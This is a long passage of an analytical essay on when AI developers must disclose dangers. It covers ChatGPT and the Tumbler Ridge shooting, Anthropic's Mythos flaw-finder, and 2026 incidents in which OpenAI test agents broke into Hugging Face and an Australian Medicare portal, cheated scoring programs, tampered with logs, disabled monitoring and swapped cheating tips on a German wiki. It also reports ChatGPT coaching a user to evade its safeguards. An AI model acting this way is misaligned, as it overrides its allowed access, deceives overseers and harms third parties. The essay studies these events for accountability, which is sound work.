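Suppose a customer tells Doyle, the hardware dealer, that she keeps imagining poisoning the well. As far as Doyle knows, he has done nothing to cause the danger, but if he takes her seriously, he ought to call the police. If he then remembers selling her the poison and answering her questions about it, he still ought to call them, and he has much less excuse for not doing so.

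In June 2025, OpenAI may have been closer to the Doyle who only listened. But Mother Jones reported that in the fall, after the ban, ChatGPT praised a gun part that Van Rootselaar had made and offered advice when the part malfunctioned. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) adds that, according to an earlier Mother Jones report, the chatbot advised her how to avoid setting off its safeguards. If those reports are right, OpenAI's product was by then helping someone the company had already banned.

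### What British Columbia claims

In July, the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had hired lawyers over OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement". On September 21, it and the local school district filed a broader complaint in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the complaint has eight counts and demands safety changes to ChatGPT as well as money. The claims include negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. No court has found any of the allegations true.

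We can see which ground a claim rests on by imagining the other one removed. The table applies this test to the three claims. Because negligence covers both silence and careless design, the table includes only the failure to warn.

| Claim | If nobody at OpenAI had known about the chats | If ChatGPT had refused to discuss violence | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent failure to warn | Fails, unless OpenAI should have known | Survives | Knowledge |
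| Aiding and abetting | Very hard to prove | Very hard to prove | Both |
| Defective product | Can survive | Loses most of its basis | Creation |

The claim that OpenAI should have called to give a warning is the easiest to understand and perhaps the hardest to win, because of the no-duty rule. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee considers failure to warn a real but difficult theory. She points out that the province alleges OpenAI's own staff had identified the danger and knew whom to call, so it isn't faulting the company for failing to predict something unpredictable.

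Aiding and abetting requires more than silence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the terrorist group's supporters from their platforms. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the court drew on the common law's reluctance to punish people for doing nothing. British Columbia therefore needs to show that ChatGPT helped, and its replies to Van Rootselaar matter more for this claim than what OpenAI's reviewers thought.

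OpenAI asked the court on November 18 to dismiss the lawsuits, which by then numbered forty-one, most of them from survivors and victims' families. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

- OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. Neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so the duty to protect third parties that courts have built on *Tarasoff* does not apply.
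- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a tangible product, so the law of defective products does not apply either.
- The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

OpenAI is right that it isn't a psychotherapist, but this only answers a claim based on its knowledge and its relationship with the user. Someone who helped create a danger can owe a warning without being anyone's therapist. The argument about products might defeat one legal claim, but it doesn't affect the moral question, because bad advice can help a killer whether or not it counts as a product. The First Amendment argument is most relevant to what ChatGPT wrote, and is a much weaker explanation of why the company could not have called the police.

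A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is a clearer test of whether creating a hazard is grounds for a duty to disclose it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cannot deny that it had noticed the account, so the dispute is about what it should have concluded from it. If the Florida plaintiff won without showing that OpenAI knew anything about the gunman, the duty would have to rest on what ChatGPT did.

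### Whether the threshold was too high

A company that reports threats needs to ask whether they are credible, because many people write violent stories and never hurt anyone. Requiring the threat to be imminent as well is harder to defend. Imminence can justify breaking down a door, because police who have several weeks can try something less forceful. But calling the police is already a fairly mild step, and it does more good when they have several weeks to act.

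The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that was its reason, it isn't a contemptible one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand flagged users would go on to kill eight people, and that police would stop a quarter of such killers if alerted. Reporting all thousand users would save two lives on average, but would also send police to 999 people who were no threat, some of them ill or very young. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot, which could be good or bad depending on how the chatbot responds.

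Many people would still accept that drawback. If reviewers singled out this account for referral, as the province alleges, OpenAI could have reported the few accounts that worried them most. It also had not promised Van Rootselaar absolute privacy. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

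In its defense, OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that the account's use fell from about thirty messages a day to about three from November. The first point matters because police can do less with a warning that doesn't identify a target. But the drop in use came months after the June decision, so it can't help justify that decision.

Altman's apology and the new rules suggest that OpenAI now thinks it made the wrong decision, but they don't prove that it broke a legal duty. A person can apologize for failing in a moral duty that the law does not enforce. US federal courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise delay making them.

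### Who may read the conversations

By early December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. On December 17, she was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools".

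The California judge did rule on December 3 that OpenAI could not keep secret most of the conversations quoted in the complaints. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the parties to publicly file nearly complete versions by December 8, omitting a name and the passages on making explosives or other weapons. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the RCMP's investigation. The judge found that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The parties still had to discuss what to remove from the full chat records.

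OpenAI gave the records to the RCMP after the shooting but refused to give them to the province. It also went to court in October to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

A bystander could have largely met its duty to disclose by telling the police what it knew. OpenAI also owes the public evidence about its own product, because millions of people use the chatbot that answered Van Rootselaar, and some of them will be planning violence. Parents, police and other developers can learn from those answers how the chatbot fails. OpenAI should still leave out anything that would help the next attacker.

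### Flaws in other companies' software

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, could find unknown security flaws by itself. Julie Guirado, who runs the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, writes in Persuasion (2026) that it found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some of them decades old. This ability emerged unintentionally as Anthropic improved the model's reasoning and coding. The company decided against a public release and gave access to chosen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could fix the flaws.

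The companies and volunteers who wrote the software had created the flaws, and Anthropic had created a new way to exploit them. Imagine half the locks in a town have a defect only a master locksmith would notice. Someone who builds a machine that opens them did not create the defect, but he has made it far more dangerous. Keeping the machine in a safe reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a thief may get into the safe or a competitor may build the same machine. Guirado notes that unauthorized users gained access to Mythos within weeks.

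Security researchers have a standard practice for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor, the company or group responsible for the software, and includes enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms it, writes a fix and keeps the finder informed. The two agree on a date to publish the fix and a description of the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if many vendors have the same problem, the finder can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for help.

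The secrecy has a time limit because a vendor could otherwise leave its customers exposed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally gives vendors ninety days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor. Customers thus learn early that a flaw exists, while only the vendor gets the evidence that an attacker could use.

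This practice assigns the finder roughly Castro's duties, so she doesn't have to write the fix or go looking for more flaws.

Anthropic had a duty to report the flaws that Mythos found because it knew about them. A team of people who had found the same flaws by hand would have owed vendors the same reports. Anthropic had further duties because it had built the model. It needed to keep the model away from criminals, warn people that similar models were coming so that they could prepare, and search important software before any wider release, since releasing the model would expose flaws that nobody had yet looked for.

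Because Anthropic created the model that finds the flaws, it may also have a duty to help repair them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's software, and a model can find flaws faster than they can fix them. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws because so many were worthless and written by AI. A developer that sends thousands of accurate reports could overwhelm volunteers too. Anthropic promised its partners and others up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Someone who had stumbled on a single flaw would not owe help on that scale.

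Models like Mythos also make it harder to set a deadline for disclosure. The usual ninety days may be too long if another company's model could find the same flaw next week, but too short for a volunteer with a hundred reports to read. Even publishing a fix is risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes that quicker.

Guirado objects that Anthropic alone decided what to tell the world and whom to bring in. The company had a good reason not to publish the flaws, since attackers would have read the list too, but that does not justify deciding alone who got help first. A large bank inside the group could search its own systems with Mythos, while a small hospital outside it had to wait for its suppliers.

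### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws. The law covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer has to act when it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.
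2. Within 72 hours, it follows with more detail, including any steps that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy, it sends a final report.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

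Under the Act, the manufacturer has the duty to report because it made the product, and the time limit starts when it learns of the attacks. Outsiders who find a flaw may report it to the authorities but don't have to. Anthropic would be an outsider if it found a flaw in someone else's browser, even though it built the model that found the flaw. Volunteers who contribute to free software that nobody sells are generally not manufacturers under the Act.

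A manufacturer that learns of a serious flaw before anyone attacks it has no duty to make these reports, though it should still fix the flaw. This gap is defensible on security grounds. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that early reporting would give governments a list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. They objected even to a 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws already under attack. The final law kept that deadline but lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. Requiring reports of every unexploited flaw would have made the list much longer and more tempting to spies and hackers.

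### A danger in a rival's model

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could test the models themselves. The companies published their findings on August 27.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its Claude models to help simulated users with clearly harmful projects. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved as well as Claude or better in most of the tests. Anthropic found that models from both companies sometimes flattered users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

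Neither company had built the other's models, so its duty to report what it found came almost entirely from knowing about it. They had also agreed to publish, but they would have had to warn of a serious danger even without an agreement. Sometimes, though, a developer has helped to create the danger it finds in a rival's model, for example if the rival built the model on weights that the developer released.

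Whom a developer should tell first depends on what it has found. If the danger is a trick that makes a rival's model help criminals, publishing it would teach the trick to more criminals, so the developer should tell the rival privately and set a deadline, as someone who finds a software flaw would. If the rival's model encourages delusions, the developer should tell the public soon, even if the rival would like more time, because users and their families can protect themselves as soon as they know and publicity doesn't help attackers. A rival may need months to retrain a model, and some bad behavior may return in a different form, so the developer should not stay silent indefinitely just because the rival promises a fix.

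A competitor's warning is open to suspicion because the competitor may gain customers from it. Two companies can reduce the suspicion by testing each other's systems and publishing the results together, since each is exposed to the same treatment. But this also gives them a reason to go easy on each other. The better safeguard is to release enough of the tests for independent experts to repeat them, except where the details would help someone cause harm.

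Rival companies can still exchange warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement for sharing information about threats and weaknesses in AI models. Private sharing suits dangerous techniques, but it works poorly when a company ignores the warning, because the people at risk never learn that anyone gave it.

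A developer also has a selfish reason not to look for dangers in other developers' models. If it finds that a rival's model helps people plan violence, it will have to ask whether its own does too. If so, it knows of a danger that it created in its own product, and warning the rival is no longer enough.

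## What AI developers knew in 2026 and when they told others

How much a frontier developer has to disclose depends partly on how much it knows that other people don't. The events of 2026 suggest that developers have more of some kinds of knowledge about their models' dangers than anyone else, but not of others.

### Where developers know more than outsiders

Developers have the greatest advantage in knowledge over outsiders when a model has not been released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in a technical report the next month that much of the activity came from a research prototype it had never meant to release. Outsiders could not have tested this model, and they would have learned little about it by studying OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold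 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

A developer also holds the records of what its agents did, but it may not have read them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for misbehavior. No outsider could carry out such a search. Until OpenAI began it, the company was a little like Burke, in that it held the evidence but had not looked at most of it. Its agents also left traces on other people's computers, and the owners sometimes noticed them before OpenAI did.

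Outside specialists often know more than a model's developer about how much harm it could do. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues tested AI models on practical problems from virology laboratories. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44 percent, roughly twice what expert virologists scored on questions in their own specialties. Any developer could have run the models, but it took dozens of virologists to write the questions and judge the answers. Similarly, OpenAI may be able to reconstruct what its agents did inside someone's network, but the owner knows which files were sensitive and which services depended on the machines.

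Developers have some advantage in forecasting because they see the next models early. People inside the companies expected AI research to accelerate when METR's team did not. But insiders can still misjudge the pace. Dario Amodei has said since before he founded Anthropic that AI was improving exponentially, yet Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) quotes him admitting that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like. A developer's advantage shrinks further when the forecast is about how governments will react or whether humanity will survive, because its private test results provide little evidence about either.

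### The attack on Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face attack, the victim knew about the harm before the creator did. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent do this and saw it using an improvised message board |
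| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's research network during a security test | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI took a shared internal service offline | Responders had found that agents had administrator-level control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its security tests after making repairs | Leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages |
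| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the break-in |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it | OpenAI learned of the attack but not of its own part in it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | It wanted to know whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate a test | It saw no link to Hugging Face |
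| July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and told it about the agents | It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | It knew that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was behind it. It had first tried to analyze the records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines.

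Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have worked out everything that happened alone. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

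What OpenAI knew in June is harder to establish than what Abbott knew about her tank. One team had seen an agent reach the internet, on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to a test, and the leaders who might have connected the two did not realize what the agents' messages meant. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees separately knew, but other courts have been reluctant to follow it. As a moral rule, combining all employees' knowledge seems too strict, since a company cannot act on a connection that nobody has made. But a company also decides how its staff report to one another, and Abbott's ignorance would be a poor excuse if her night watchman saw solvent dripping and had nobody to tell.

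OpenAI's main failure before July 20 was therefore that it did not find out what was happening. Once it had the evidence, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its hardest decision to defend is resuming the tests on July 7, two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents were on the internet again by July 8.

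### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. The three stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise.

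The brief visit produced a somewhat different account from OpenAI's. OpenAI's technical report described agents that tried to cheat on a test by finding the solutions online. In a post, Greenblatt (2026) emphasized that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scoring program.

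The investigators could examine only the period that OpenAI chose, July 7 to 13. It began after the decisions of June 27 and July 5 and ended before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. So even a perfect account of that week could not have settled whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which somebody had already destroyed the wreckage.

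METR has since said that outsiders should be able to do much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. That is a reasonable defense of the six-day visit as a first step, but it does not justify treating the result as a complete explanation.

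### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also entered several Australian government websites in June, and there the creator knew about the intrusion when the victim did not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives the main dates:

- **June 18:** an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it did not access any personal health records.
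- **August:** OpenAI learned of this while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack.
- **September 10:** it notified the government by emailing a publicly available address.
- **Late September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.
- **October 6:** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

The government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened, and between ten and forty days after OpenAI did. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the email. OpenAI was the best-informed observer in this case, and its silence left the government no way to protect itself.

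Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts instead of ministers. He called this inadequate and said the company had learned to notify people even with partial information.

Castro had a better reason to check her results than OpenAI did. A false alarm about the well could ruin two workshops, whereas a mistaken private message to the Australian government would have embarrassed mainly OpenAI. The company could have told the government in August that one of its models had probably entered the portal and that it was still investigating. The agency that runs Medicare could then have checked its own records, which OpenAI could not do.

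Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also said at the hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. Only Anthropic could have done that search, so outsiders could not easily check the result. The statement is more useful than silence, but it is only as reliable as the search method, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins in July had missed some records.

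### How companies control information about risk

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the histories of tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies to describe four kinds of practice that can hide a risk:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do and how they do it.
- **Information visibility:** controlling what people inside and outside the company can see.
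- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

Ethyl did the first two when its owners paid for the Bureau of Mines study and the company obtained a veto over publication. OpenAI affected what research people did by choosing the week that METR could examine, although it also made the research possible.

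For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, to exchange advice on cheating in tests. Nolan reports that a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, so they knew about the problem but may not have known who had caused it. The agents stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out.

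OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. The company said the incident was similar to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for such disclosures. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. US law did not require a report. The lack of a standard might explain some uncertainty about how to disclose the incident, but the people who ran the wiki needed only a short message.

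Amodei made a broader accusation that month. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. According to Infobae, he said that too much of the industry had presented the technology as positively as possible, but that Anthropic never had. His accusation deserves attention because he is an insider, but it also made his own company look better than its competitors, and it doesn't establish what any particular company hid.

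The industry can still be accused of lying even though its leaders had warned of catastrophe for years, because a company that talks openly about human extinction may not have disclosed an incident involving a wiki. A general warning does the company little harm and gives nobody anything to check, whereas victims can learn what to look for from a report of a specific incident.

Developers disclosed some incidents promptly. On July 6, a day after finding the damage, OpenAI reported the flaw in its internal service to JFrog, the software's maker. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins in July, and neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed anything. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on September 16 OpenAI published a framework that favored transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations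 of incidents and had told the New South Wales government of a new incident within 48 hours.

The notices to companies and agencies that had detected nothing are the best evidence of candor, because the recipients might never have found out otherwise. The announcement about Hugging Face is weaker evidence, because the victim had already gone public and had an OpenAI server's name in its files. Common Dreams reported that some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness, while Krueger said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. Both reactions can be right, because a prompt warning fulfills the duty to disclose a danger but not the duty to avoid causing it.

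### Lawsuits that use developers' own words

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

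Much of the nonprofit groups' case comes from statements by the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes. Athrappully writes that the complaint also cites a securities filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

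These statements show what executives feared but not what they knew. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate that nobody can check. The companies' incident reports are stronger evidence for the complaint's claim that they cannot reliably control their systems.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It is asking the court to order changes, impose penalties and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct.

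OpenAI certainly knew that its models could attack computers, since it was testing how well they did so. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI knew that the models were not securely contained. The best public evidence on that is the company's own account of the signals in May, June and early July.

The state also uses other disclosures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's announcement in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

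Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The two accusations are consistent, since a company can disclose enough to show that it knew of a danger while withholding the details. But a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that disclosing a danger invites a lawsuit and earns the company no credit for openness.

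OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards. His reply doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ignored warning signs, but it does raise a fair question about whether the state is suing the worst offender or the company that has published the most. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22. By late November, neither lawsuit had produced a ruling.

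Keeping quiet would not have protected the companies from lawsuits. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings (Fischer 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The nonprofits' November suit also names Google and Meta, though the news reports quote warnings only from leaders of the other three companies.

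### Whether legal exposure excuses silence

A developer could escape its duty to disclose by doing enough damage if the expense of lawsuits counted as a cost of disclosure, as the developer might argue it should. In the earlier illustration, Abbott had to warn the town if it would cost her $400,000 or less. Suppose the warning would lead the town to discover that she owed it $500,000 for the clean-up, and that she would also spend $30,000 on lawyers. If both counted as costs of warning, the total would be $530,000 and she could keep quiet.

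The $500,000 should not count, because she owes it to the town whether or not anyone finds out. Only the $30,000 is a cost of speaking, and it is far below her limit. Similarly, a developer cannot excuse its silence by pointing to compensation it owes or penalties it deserves for careless testing.

Some legal risks are valid reasons against disclosure. A court might misunderstand a tentative finding, or punish one company for admitting a risk that its competitors share and deny. Defending against a weak lawsuit can also be expensive. These risks could excuse a company from publishing a minor detail, but hardly from telling a government that an agent had been inside its health system. A person in Abbott's position who feared prison could invoke her right not to incriminate herself. That right limits what the state may force her to say, but it doesn't remove her duty to the people drinking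 the water. American corporations don't have that right.

Legal exposure does more harm to a developer's incentives. OpenAI could report some 80 incidents partly because it searched for them. A company that kept poor records and never searched would have given prosecutors much less to quote. Companies may therefore avoid looking for hazards as well as hide the ones they know about. The rule that often keeps evidence of later repairs out of court does little to prevent this, because many courts exclude the repairs but admit the investigation that led to them.

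Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of reform. Lawmakers could change the rules on liability and immunity, or expand legal privileges so that some internal findings stay out of court. They could also protect people who report risks, limit confidentiality, improve scientific oversight, move risk assessment outside the company, or require experiments. The last two would make it harder for a company to protect itself by not looking for risks. Immunity is riskier, since a company could harm people and then escape liability by admitting it.

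Aviation has a narrower model. Since the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration has generally waived the penalty when a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar policy for AI could reduce the penalty for developers that report an incident within days of discovering it, but keep them liable for the damage. OpenAI's email of September 10 would have come too late to qualify, and Australia could still have asked the company to pay for checking its systems.

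## Who must report and who may report under AI laws

No AI law in force in 2026 gave OpenAI a clear deadline for telling Australia that its model had entered the Medicare portal. The European Union and California require reports of some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 1, 2027. All four laws place this duty on the company that developed the model. Other people may report incidents, and some employees have legal protection when they do.

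### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The three American states use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

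- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
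- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The state entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the January bill to amend the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

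| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
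| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
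| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, but the states can fine only the large ones for breaking it.

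Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets no reporting deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health.

New York's shorter deadline was a compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which would have given companies 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the wording about reasonable belief. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The reasonable-belief wording matters because a company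 can nearly always say it is still investigating, as OpenAI did about Australia. In New York, a developer that reasonably believes an incident has happened will have to report it while it investigates.

But most of what went wrong in 2026 would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known physical injury, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The agents' tampering with logs could still qualify as deception, but only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge. The intrusion into the Medicare portal and the use of the German wiki would be even harder to fit into the definition.

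The EU law has a different gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype that its developer never means to release could therefore fall outside the Act, though much of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from such a prototype. The states' definitions have no such exception, and their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

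### What everyone else may do

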